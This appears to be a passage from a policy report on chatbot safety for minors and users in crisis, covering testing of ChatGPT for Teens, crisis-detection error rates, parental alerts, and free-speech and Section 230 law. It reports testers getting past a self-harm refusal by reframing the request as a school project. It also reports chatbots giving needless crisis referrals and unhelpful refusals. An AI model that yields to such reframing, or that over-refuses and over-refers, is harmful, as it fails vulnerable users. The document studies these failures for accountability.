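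Nine of the chatbots saved their reasoning, so Mock and colleagues could look for where the replies went wrong. The graders' model marked 66% of replies as failures when the reasoning did not recognise a risk, 58% when it recognised the risk but did not plan every step the situation required, and 14% when it did both. Easier cases may account for part of that difference, because a chatbot is more likely to plan well when the danger is obvious.

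The model's reasoning about the teenager's opening message left out only 1% of the warning signs, but it mentioned another 30% without treating them as a risk. A reader of the reasoning would find those signs, even though the model had not identified the obvious risk.

In 6% of cases the reasoning identified a risk but then skipped or delayed a step that the criteria required, almost always because the teenager had refused help. In the Maryland school case, *Eisel*, the girl's denial did not end the counsellors' duty, and a family could argue that a chatbot should not give up just because a teenager refuses help. Such saved reasoning would be strong evidence for the family. It would resemble the record of the overridden alert in the Illinois pharmacy case, although no employee may have seen the reasoning. Reasoning text can leave out things that influenced the reply, so the lack of any mention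 of a risk would be weaker evidence.

After a teenager pushed back against a refusal, failures involving help with substance misuse also rose, by 11.9 percentage points without the added instruction and by 4.0 points with it. A family's lawyer would therefore want to read the rest of a conversation even if the chatbot's first reply was good.

### ChatGPT for Teens before and after its launch

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested a finished product, with its classifiers and settings in place. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for accounts that ChatGPT identifies as belonging to 13- to 17-year-olds. ChatGPT for Teens does not have its own model. The Institute had already tested ChatGPT's teenage accounts in July and early August, so it repeated the same prompts between late August and late September.

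Three child and adolescent psychiatrists first decided that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers then recorded what the replies offered to an account registered to a 13-year-old.

| What the reply did | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
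| Gave any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

For suicide and self-harm, 77% of replies named a hotline after the launch, down from 88%. The figure fell from 63% to 3% for depression and rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. Swings this large suggest that product changes altered the replies, rather than that ChatGPT had become worse at recognizing distress in general. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the Institute could not attribute the differences to the teenage settings alone.

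The Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18, partly because it fell below a 95% threshold on three of five severe harms. But the clinicians judged much of what ChatGPT wrote to be sound, and it generally did not provide methods of self-harm or help users conceal it. Whether a reply names a hotline is also an imperfect measure, because a reply that persuades a child to wake her mother might be better than one that only gives a number.

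ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, an attention disorder, though the experts judged that none of the 30 needed one. The Institute worries that teenagers who see such referrals constantly will stop reading them.

This test is valuable because, unlike SAFE-Teen and the multi-turn study, it examined the product that teenagers use. However, the Institute did not measure how consistently its reviewers scored the replies. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media also receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, so the harsh rating at least did not favour a funder.

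In November 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI handled explicit mentions of suicide better than before but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions in teenagers. Those services have since moved to newer models, and the 2026 tests still found the same weakness, though it was much smaller in the best models.

### Fiction, jokes and denials

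Fiction and humour can cause a detector to flag harmless writing or miss real danger. Sewell Setzer's last messages to Character.AI could have been read as harmless or as a sign of real danger.

Harmless dark writing is much more common than a crisis, so even a good detector can wrongly flag many users. Suppose that in one week 20,000 of a service's million users write grim fiction or jokes about dying. A detector that correctly dismisses nine in ten of them still flags 2,000 people who are in no danger, which is more than the 1,500 users who might be in crisis.

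Users can easily cause the opposite error on purpose. One of the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers, writing as a 13-year-old, asked for help with self-harm and was refused, then presented the same request as a school project and as an ordinary household question. Another tester described going three days without sleep, hearing voices and receiving secret messages, then claimed to have been joking. ChatGPT replied that it had removed those disclosures from its memory, though it also recommended talking to an adult.

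Users have good reasons to want a record of a crisis disclosure erased, and a provider should normally delete it when an adult asks. But software that looks for signs of crisis across several conversations then has one fewer to find. The Institute recommends treating a request to erase a crisis disclosure as a safety event in itself.

Asking is often the simplest way to tell a joke from a plan. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, almost all replies to the prompts that called for a crisis resource contained a question, such as whether the user felt faint at that moment. After the launch, only 13% did. OpenAI may have wanted shorter replies that did not prolong conversations, but the change also gave the service fewer chances to find out that it had mistaken a joke for a plan or a plan for a joke.

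### How far experts agree on a good reply

Practitioners who work with vulnerable children also want chatbots to ask questions before giving advice. Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, interviewed 19 of them in the United States, including social workers, therapists and psychologists. Each practitioner saw two or three invented messages from young people, with two real chatbot replies to each.

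In one message, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, and one chatbot reply simply suggested presents. The child had not presented the relationship as a problem, and practitioners were alarmed that the chatbot missed the danger. The message contained no words of distress, so a detector built to look for suicidal language would also have missed it.

The practitioners also criticised replies that refused to help. One said that when a child already believes nobody will listen, a refusal confirms it. They preferred replies that acknowledged the child's feelings, asked about the circumstances and pointed to a person who could help. One warned that telling a child that school staff must report abuse, though accurate, could frighten her out of speaking to them.

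The practitioners disagreed about particular replies. When a chatbot told a child to speak to their mother, one practitioner thought the advice could be very dangerous in the circumstances, and another approved of it. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and the replies came from models that a comparison website chose at random. The interviews are therefore a poor guide to how today's chatbots perform, but their evidence about professional judgement is less dated.

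Larger exercises found similar disagreement. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists whether more than 1,800 replies in serious mental health situations were desirable, and they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, according to the company's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Two people guessing between two equally common answers would agree half the time. In a study by Jafari and colleagues, which Peart and colleagues cite, three psychiatrists agreed poorly on 360 chatbot replies because some put safety first while others gave more weight to keeping the person talking or to cultural context.

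Mock and colleagues measured agreement among three clinicians rating the same conversations, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The clinicians scored 0.55, even after joint sessions to align their standards. One recurring question was whether asking about a risk might give the teenager a new worry.

This makes it harder to say what a reasonable provider would have replied, much as the experts in *Nally* failed to give the California court a clear standard for counsellors. But the two support workers in the multi-turn study chose the same level of reply in 15 of 18 cases, and in all 18 they agreed that the reply should at least suggest support. A court could therefore more safely fault a provider whose model failed to address a warning sign than one whose model gave a gentle reply instead of an urgent one.

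### How many users are in crisis

OpenAI's estimates from October 2025 are still the main figures for how common crises are on a general chat service. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% showed signs of possible psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, so the shares cannot be added together.

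The shares are smaller when measured by messages. About 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, and 0.01% contained signs of psychosis or mania.

ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute. If OpenAI's estimated shares had stayed the same, about 1.5 million people a week would now show explicit signs of suicidal planning, and about 700,000 would show signs of psychosis or mania. The shares may well have changed, and OpenAI warns that its estimates could shift substantially as its methods improve, because small differences in measurement have a large effect on shares this low.

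In a late 2025 survey of 2,000 British adults for the charity Mental Health UK, cited by Peart and colleagues, 37% had used a chatbot for their mental health or wellbeing. Of those users, 66% found it beneficial, 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide, and 9% said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. The answers are self-reported, cover no fixed period, and cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. They do suggest that a provider's weekly count of explicit statements misses many people who are struggling.

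### Why most flags are wrong

The formula from the previous section, which gives the share of flagged users who were flagged correctly, produces very different results when the condition is rare. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users and 1,500 of them are in crisis, the 0.15% in OpenAI's estimate. Its detector catches 90% of the users in crisis and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

The detector finds 1,350 people in crisis and misses 150. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. Only about 12% of the 11,335 people it flags are in crisis. OpenAI compares its task to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

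Changing the threshold moves the errors from one group to the other, as these invented figures show.

| Threshold | People in crisis found | People in crisis missed | Others wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 95%, wrongly flags 5%) | 1,425 | 75 | 49,925 | 3% |
| Middle (catches 90%, wrongly flags 1%) | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| High (catches 50%, wrongly flags 0.05%) | 750 | 750 | 499 | 60% |

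Even with the high threshold, two in five flags are wrong, and the detector misses half of the people in crisis.

The 1% error rate is also harder to achieve than it sounds, because it applies to each user over the whole week. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, and its errors were independent, a user who sent 100 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag. Real errors tend to cluster in particular users and subjects, so the true figure would be lower, but a provider that advertises a 1% error rate needs to say whether the rate is per message or per user.

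Human review can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose trained reviewers read all 11,335 flagged conversations from the middle threshold, confirm 90% of the real crises and dismiss 95% of the false alarms. They would keep the flags on 1,215 people in crisis and 499 others, so 71% of the remaining flags would be correct. But at five minutes per conversation, a service with a billion users would need about 23,600 full-time reviewers. A provider with fewer reviewers has to use a higher threshold and miss more people in crisis.

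A specialised service has an easier task. If 10% of a mental health app's users were in crisis, 91% of the people flagged by the detector with the middle threshold would be in crisis. The Institute reports that some mental health apps for teenagers call a parent within 15 minutes of an explicit disclosure, and it considers this a better standard than ChatGPT's. Part of the difference is that a smaller share of such an app's alarms would be false.

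### Changing the reply or calling someone

How a service should respond to a flag depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A 12% chance that someone is suicidal is easily enough to justify a careful question or a hotline number in the next reply. The 9,985 people wrongly flagged would experience a slightly odd moment in a conversation. This leaves open whether such referrals help the people who need them, and the ADHD prompts show that too many can be a nuisance.

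The same flag is a poor reason to call the police. Officers would visit more than seven people who were not in crisis for each one who was, and a visit can frighten someone, expose a private conversation or put a distressed person in danger. Before involving anyone else, a provider needs stronger evidence, such as a stated plan, repeated signs or a human reviewer's agreement.

This distinction fits the "reason to know" test, which a plaintiff can meet by showing that a reasonable person would have acted as though the fact were true. A reasonable person would not conclude from one flag that a user was in crisis, but might well treat her as if she were when that meant only using gentler words.

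OpenAI's alerts for adults follow a cautious version of this approach. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult nominate a friend or relative. If automated systems detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify that person. A small team of trained reviewers then reviews the case, aiming to finish within an hour, and decides whether to send a message. The message gives only the general reason for the alert, without the chat. Because the user chose the contact in advance, the alert intrudes less than a call to a stranger, but it does not help the many people who never nominate anyone.

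ChatGPT can alert parents who have linked their account to their teenager's. To find out what triggers these alerts, the Youth AI Safety Institute linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents. Testers then explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for five minutes to an hour. No parent received an alert.

Two accounts that testers had used for weeks did produce four alerts in total. The two alerts before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the two after the launch came within an hour. The Institute concluded that alerts depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on the severity of a single conversation.

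OpenAI disputes this, and told ABC News that most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. It says accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, a requirement it added to its help pages after seeing the Institute's draft. The Institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer. Four alerts are too few to establish how the system decides when to send one, and a high threshold would explain the results about as well as a reliance on history. Under either explanation, a child who discloses a crisis for the first time on a newly linked account has less protection than her parents probably expect.

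Lowering the threshold would reach more of those children, but it would also send more false alarms, and some alerts would go to parents who should not receive them. Cha and colleagues warn that a guardian who receives an alert may be the person harming the child, and one of the Institute's invented users was a 14-year-old with an abusive father. California's SB 1119 does not require notice to a parent when it would risk serious harm to the child. To use that exception, a provider has to recognise from the same conversation that the child's home is unsafe, which a child may mention even less directly than suicide.

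## Would free-speech law or Section 230 block such a rule?

Free-speech law and Section 230 probably would not block the rule outright, but the First Amendment sets a minimum for how much a provider must know to be liable. The amendment bars American governments from abridging freedom of speech. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court has applied it to damages awards as well as criminal laws, so it reaches a family's negligence suit. Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post, is a weaker obstacle because a chat service generates its own replies.

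### What booksellers and shopkeepers had to know

The Court explained why knowledge matters in *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had made it a crime for a bookseller to keep an obscene book in his shop, even if he did not know what was in it. The First Amendment does not protect obscene books, but the Court still overturned a bookseller's conviction. Under such a rule, a seller would stock only the books he had inspected, and because he could not read everything, the public would lose lawful books too. The Court left open how much knowledge a state must prove, but accepted that circumstances could show what a bookseller knew, without a witness who had seen him read the book.

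A chat provider can't argue that it has too much to read, because its software can process every message. But the software's mistakes could have the same effect on lawful speech. In the earlier example of a crisis detector, 88% of the flagged users were not in crisis. A provider liable for every crisis it should have noticed would be tempted to restrict what it told those users too.

*Ginsberg v. New York* (1968) is closer to the rule for bars. The owner of a Long Island luncheonette had sold a 16-year-old boy magazines with nude pictures, which adults could lawfully buy. The Court upheld a New York law that banned "knowingly" selling such material to anyone under 17. Under that law, a seller acted knowingly if he had reason to know the buyer's age, or a "ground for belief which warrants further inspection or inquiry". An honest mistake excused him if he had made a reasonable attempt to find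 out the buyer's true age.

New York's wording went further than the Restatement's "reason to know" because it required a seller with grounds for suspicion to inquire further. Under a similar chatbot law, a user's remark about ninth-grade homework might oblige the provider to ask her age, but the provider would not have to investigate users who gave no sign of being young. The Court also required little evidence of harm, asking only whether the legislature could rationally believe that the magazines were bad for children. It has required stronger evidence to restrict speech that isn't sexual.

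In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to send indecent messages online to someone the sender knew was under 18. The government argued that the knowledge requirement protected adults. The Court replied that most online forums were open to everyone, so anyone could silence a discussion among adults by announcing that a 17-year-old was present. At the time, speakers had no effective way to keep minors out without also excluding adults.

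A private chat has less of this problem because each reply goes to one account, so a provider can treat one user as 14 without changing what anyone else receives. The problem returns if the provider can't tell who is 14 and gives everyone the children's version. In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), the Court struck down a ban on selling the general public books unsuitable for children. California's SB 1119 differs because it lets a provider determine users' ages instead of limiting everyone, but an adult who won't prove his age could still get the children's limits.

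### What changed with *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*

Texas requires a website to verify that its visitors are adults if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. The Supreme Court upheld this law six to three in June 2025. The majority reasoned that a state's power to keep minors from material that is obscene for them includes ordinary means of enforcement such as requiring proof of age, as states do for alcohol. It added that adults, though entitled to see the material, have no right to avoid proving their age first.

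The majority therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The dissenters wanted strict scrutiny, under which a state must show that no less restrictive law would work.

The ruling makes even a "should have known" test fairly secure for sexual role-play. If a state can require a provider to check everyone's age before offering such a feature, it can probably also hold the provider liable if it doesn't check and a child uses the feature.

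Advocacy groups disagree about how far the reasoning in *Paxton* extends. CHILD USA, a child-protection group, reads it as support for requiring chatbots to have age checks, safe default settings and rapid referral to human staff. Public Knowledge, which campaigns on internet policy, accepts in *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* that age limits on erotic chatbots probably satisfy *Paxton*, but it opposes wider limits because both minors and adults would lose chances to express themselves and learn.

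The narrower view fits the opinion better because the majority's argument starts from material that minors have no right to see. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and said states have no general power to decide which ideas children may encounter. A 14-year-old has a right to read about depression or to discuss Hamlet's thoughts of death.

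Lower courts have not agreed on where the limit lies. In February 2026 a federal judge blocked a Virginia law that limited children under 16 to one hour a day on social media by default (Bissell, *Court Hits Pause on Virginia's Social Media Restrictions for Minors*). SB 1119 has similar default time limits. But in June the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Ohio's law requiring parental consent. Masnick and Gellis, who write for the technology blog Techdirt and oppose such laws, see the decision as proof that age checks are spreading beyond pornography, as they predicted after *Paxton*.

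In a similar dispute in August, Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, refused to stop California from enforcing a 2024 law's limits on personalised feeds for minors against TikTok, Meta and YouTube, because the companies had not shown that the limits were likely to violate the First Amendment. The ruling did not address the law's approach to determining age, which SB 1119 borrows.

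Courts can block a law even if it requires knowledge. Arkansas prohibited social media platforms from using features they know can have harmful effects, but a federal judge blocked the ban in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) reports the judge's finding that the ban prohibited too much protected speech compared with what the state could legitimately ban. That law required knowledge of a feature's effects on users. A chatbot law that required knowledge of a particular user's age would restrict far less speech because it would change the service only for that user.

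### Whether a chatbot's reply is speech

These limits matter only if the First Amendment covers what a chatbot writes. In May 2025 the judge in Megan Garcia's case accepted that Character.AI could assert its users' right to receive speech. She relied partly on a 1976 case in which a beer seller challenged an Oklahoma law on behalf of the young men it stopped her from serving. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". She found that the company had compared its characters to video games and social media without adequately explaining why words strung together by a language model are speech.

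The order left open whether chatbot replies are protected speech, and the case settled in January 2026 before any appeals court decided the question.

On his blog, Eric Goldman calls the judge's doubt plainly wrong because stringing words together is speech. He thinks the defendants weakened their case by relying on users' right to listen instead of claiming a right to publish. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, adds in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that people now use AI throughout their work to communicate, find information and create knowledge. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) argues that the alternative to protecting AI output is a government that can decide what AI may tell people.

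Garcia argued that output is not speech unless it reflects a human being's intention to communicate. Her side cited a 1983 appeals court decision about a talking cat whose owners had to buy a business licence to exhibit him, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. The judges in that case doubted that a cat had free-speech rights. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, made the same argument as Garcia in a brief in her case, contending that a model produces text by applying statistical methods to its training data, with no expressive purpose.

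The argument from Blackie is the weaker one, because the companies that make chatbots have speech rights and nobody claims that the chatbots themselves do. The argument about intention is stronger, since no employee chooses the words of a given reply, but it doesn't account for users' interest in receiving information. If chatbot replies had no protection at all, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor, and users would lose information that the First Amendment exists to protect. The companies also make some expressive choices, such as OpenAI's written instructions on how ChatGPT should discuss suicide.

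Mei (2026) concludes in *The Disintegration of Free Speech* that current doctrine protects AI-generated content despite the harm it does, and wants courts to rebuild the doctrine. At a September 2026 panel hosted by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Megan Iorio of EPIC said that some of what developers do is expressive and some is not.

The Florida judge drew a similar line in the product liability claims, letting them proceed over defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not over the ideas or expressions in it. Goldman replies that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. In an Illinois case, a court rejected claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive, reasoning that "First Amendment protections do not disappear simply because expression is impactful".

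This is a problem for any rule modelled on the one for bars, because applying the test to the reply brings the claim closer to a claim about ideas. A family could avoid some of the problem by also suing over conduct, such as a provider's failure to send a flagged account to a reviewer.

### Books, songs and messages that people blamed for deaths

According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, Character.AI argued that courts have consistently dismissed claims over speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide or homicide. The best-known precedent is *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), in which parents sued the singer Ozzy Osbourne over the suicide of their 19-year-old son. A singer can't know which of his listeners is in danger, and a California appeals court held that the death was not foreseeable and that the First Amendment protected the songs.

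The court in *McCollum* also gave a reason that helps families in chatbot cases. Osbourne had recorded the songs years earlier, so there was no "dynamic interaction with, or live importuning of, particular listeners". A chatbot interacts with a particular person and can reply to his own account of his despair.

A publisher's knowledge can also defeat a free-speech defence. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let families go ahead with a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the argument, that it knew and intended that criminals would use the book, which is much more than a "should have known" standard requires.

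Courts have disagreed about whether the First Amendment protects people who encourage suicide in private messages. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on advising or encouraging suicide but kept its ban on assisting it. In 2019 Massachusetts' highest court upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend to go through with his suicide, and rejected her First Amendment defence. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, notes that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide, so calling chatbot output speech doesn't settle the case.

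OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defence in the suit over the shooting at Florida State University. The widow of one victim has asked the court to reject it, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A ruling could become the next important decision on whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output.

### Section 230

Congress passed Section 230 partly because two court rulings had made it legally safer for online services not to check what others posted. In 1991 a federal court in New York held that CompuServe, an early online service, was not liable for a defamatory newsletter because it neither knew nor had reason to know what the newsletter said. Four years later a New York state court held that another service, Prodigy, could be liable as a publisher because it moderated its message boards.

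Section 230 forbids courts to treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a man asked a court to hold AOL liable for defamatory posts because he had told the company about them. The appeals court refused, reasoning that liability based on notice would encourage services to delete whatever anyone complained about. Section 230 therefore generally rules out a "knew or should have known" test for other people's posts.

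A chatbot's reply is different because the law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company that trains a model, writes its instructions and runs it to produce a reply seems at least partly responsible for the words.

Courts have started to apply this reasoning to advertisements. In *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), people who had responded to misleading ads on Facebook and Instagram alleged that Meta's AI had generated some of the ads' images and text. According to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, the judge held that this degree of participation "is not protected by section 230", though the plaintiffs still lost. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes *Bouck* and an earlier case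 against Meta as part of a trend in which judges are becoming more reluctant to apply Section 230 at the start of a case when plaintiffs allege that AI helped make the unlawful content.

*The Pipe, Not the Posts*, by Crowell & Moring, a law firm that favours wider protection, cites a 2024 decision that X kept its Section 230 immunity when it used generative AI to moderate posts. That decision helps services that sort other people's words, but the chatbots involved in the deaths were not doing that. A provider may have a better argument that users wrote some of the material. On Character.AI, for example, users create the characters, though the company's model still writes the replies.

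Defendants in chatbot cases have mostly relied on other defenses. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) finds that courts usually decide these cases under ordinary tort law without discussing Section 230. In its Georgia example, a court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit over false statements by ChatGPT, partly because the company's warnings and its work to reduce errors showed it had not been negligent.

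If plaintiffs avoid Section 230 by arguing that a reply is the company's own content, the company can claim that the reply is its own protected speech. Crowell & Moring had expected the First Amendment to protect companies wherever Section 230 did not, but the firm now says that the August ruling on California's personalised feeds casts doubt on this.

A provider that loses a Section 230 argument early may also have to wait to appeal. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, dismissed Meta's immediate appeals of rulings that had partly denied it immunity (Nguyen, 2026, *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). The case could then continue into discovery.

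Congress has not settled the matter. A 2023 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would have removed Section 230 protection from claims about generative AI, but it did not pass. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would let people bring federal product liability claims over AI systems. Public Knowledge doubts a new law is needed, because existing product liability law may already cover these harms.

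### Challenges to state chatbot laws and federal pre-emption

No court appears to have ruled on whether a state companion-chatbot law violates the First Amendment. The nearest case is xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on software that generates realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs. A federal judge refused to block that law in September 2026, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge did not discuss the free-speech claim, and xAI has appealed. Because delay counted against xAI, companies that want to stop the chatbot laws due to start in 2027 have reason to sue soon.

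NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, is already challenging related laws. In November it sued over New York's SAFE for Kids Act and Vermont's code for online services that children use (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*). Vermont requires "proportionate" age checks, but NetChoice argues that the law does not define them clearly or protect a company that picks one method over another (Sugue, 2026, *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*). A "should have known" rule for chatbots that left "reasonable provider" undefined would invite the same objection.

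Federal law could also displace state rules. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains. In April 2026 the department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law, which is separate from the state's Chatbot Safety Act. Efforts in Congress to pre-empt state AI laws had failed by then, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

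An executive order alone can't cancel a state law. This order also told the president's advisers not to propose pre-empting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, so rules for minors face less political risk than rules for adults.

COPPA, the federal law on children's data, has a pre-emption clause that bars states from imposing inconsistent liability for the activities it covers. A state law that made a provider liable for collecting data from a child it should have known was under 13 might conflict with COPPA's actual-knowledge test. Liability for a harmful reply is less likely to be pre-empted, because COPPA doesn't regulate replies.

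### The safest test for minors and for adults in crisis

For minors, the safest model is the statute in *Ginsberg*. A provider would be liable if it had reason to know the user's age, or had grounds to ask and did not, but it would have a defence if it made a reasonable attempt to find out. The legal basis for this rule is strongest for sexual material, where *Paxton* would probably allow a stricter duty to check everyone's age. For replies about self-harm, a state would need a narrow target, such as encouraging a child to hurt herself, because minors have a right to discuss suicide. A duty to check every user's age before any conversation would be the most open to legal challenge, since it would burden adults asking about subjects such as tax or poetry.

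Adults in crisis have full speech rights, and the Supreme Court's decision in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) suggests caution about a "should have known" standard. The Court held that a state can't convict someone of making threats merely because a reasonable person would have found the words threatening. The state must show that the speaker was at least reckless about how others would take them.

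*Counterman* was a criminal case, and the Court has long allowed private individuals to win defamation damages for carelessness, so a negligence standard for adults is not certain to fail. The safest rule would still require actual knowledge of the crisis (or wilful blindness to it) and a reply that encouraged or assisted self-harm. Recklessness is probably the lowest standard a legislature could adopt with some confidence. A provider would meet either test if its staff had read a user's plan, but not if its software had merely missed scattered hints.

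A state could use a lower threshold for a duty to show a crisis line, because a mistake only adds a sentence to the chat. But such a duty still compels speech. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that required pregnancy centres to post notices, although it has allowed states to require sellers to disclose plain facts about their own services. A hotline number is a plain fact about someone else's service, so a court might not treat it as that kind of disclosure.

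## Would such liability make users safer?

Nobody appears to have measured whether liability makes chat services safer, and the state chatbot laws are too new for a before-and-after comparison. Dram shop liability seems to reduce road deaths, but cutting off a distressed user can cause harm that refusing a drunk customer does not. The effect on safety would depend largely on how providers responded to the threat of lawsuits and how users responded to the resulting changes.

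### The case for liability

Supporters expect liability to make providers act on warning signs that their systems already detect. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm while ChatGPT carried on the conversation. A company that might have to pay damages in such a case has a reason to make its chatbot respond differently when a message is flagged.

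Companies that do this voluntarily can stop. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that large AI companies have kept only half of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023, though those commitments were not specifically about children. It also cites leaked documents showing that Meta trained chatbots to message users first to bring them back. A legal duty would still apply when safety conflicts with keeping users engaged, and it would also cover the less careful apps that teenagers may prefer.

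Nonnecke replies to critics who fear for innovation that decades of safety rules did not ruin the car and toy industries, and that published crash ratings led carmakers to compete on safety. This comparison supports safety standards and public ratings more than it supports lawsuits. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *The GUARD Act Would Add Protections Desperately Needed for Children Using AI* addresses liability more directly. It backs the AI LEAD Act because the act could make companies liable for failing to take "reasonable care" in designing chatbots.

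Damages also compensate families, but only if the company can pay. Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's technology, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026), so the technology could stay in use after the company that families sued is gone. The threat of damages does little to deter a start-up that would go bankrupt before paying them.

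### The case that liability would backfire

In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, law professor Miers and law student Yeh argue that the threat of lawsuits would make chatbots worse for people in distress. They reason that no provider can prevent every suicide, so a provider that could be liable for any conversation later linked to a death will protect itself by giving out the 988 crisis number at the first mention of distress or by ending the conversation. Either response can deepen a user's shame or hopelessness. They also expect companies to invest less in detecting suicide risk if better detection brings more lawsuits.

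*From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes chatbots that already behave this way, readily answering mild questions about sadness but responding to high-risk ones with a refusal or a standard hotline referral. A teenager confiding in someone for the first time may take that as a rejection. Seven of the paper's 14 authors work or have worked for Microsoft, which makes the chatbot Copilot. The paper does not test whether fear of liability explains the design, and clinical caution could produce the same replies.

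Miers and Yeh overstate what California's law requires. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee summarises the main requirement as maintaining a crisis protocol, and an operator that has one can keep talking to a distressed user. A family suing under the statute must show a violation, not just that a death followed a conversation. The fear is more reasonable for ordinary negligence suits, which are less predictable.

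Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* adds that about half of people who die by suicide had told a doctor, within around the previous month, that they did not intend to kill themselves. This is a good argument against expecting a provider to predict a death, but it is weaker when a user has stated a plan and the family's complaint is about how the chatbot replied.

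The critics' prediction also assumes that a provider risks liability only by continuing to talk with a suicidal user. If a court could find it unreasonable to end the conversation abruptly, cutting the user off would carry legal risk too.

### What users do after a hotline referral

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis. After using it, 60% took a step that experts recommend: 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. None reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot had repeatedly referred them to one. One user, frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", went to sleep.

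About a third of respondents had turned to AI because they feared being judged, and a quarter because they did not want to burden anyone. A referral directs these users to another person, which is what they were avoiding. A user in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) described avoiding the 988 crisis line because it had checked their location. Clinicians in the same study generally supported referral to human care but recognised that it could feel like abandonment.

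The survey is a weak basis for estimating how often chatbots help. Respondents came through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a charity, and 79% were satisfied with their chatbot. Only four described active suicidal thoughts, and the survey necessarily excluded people who had died. Several of the survey's researchers also worked on Kaveladze and colleagues' paper, so the two are not independent.

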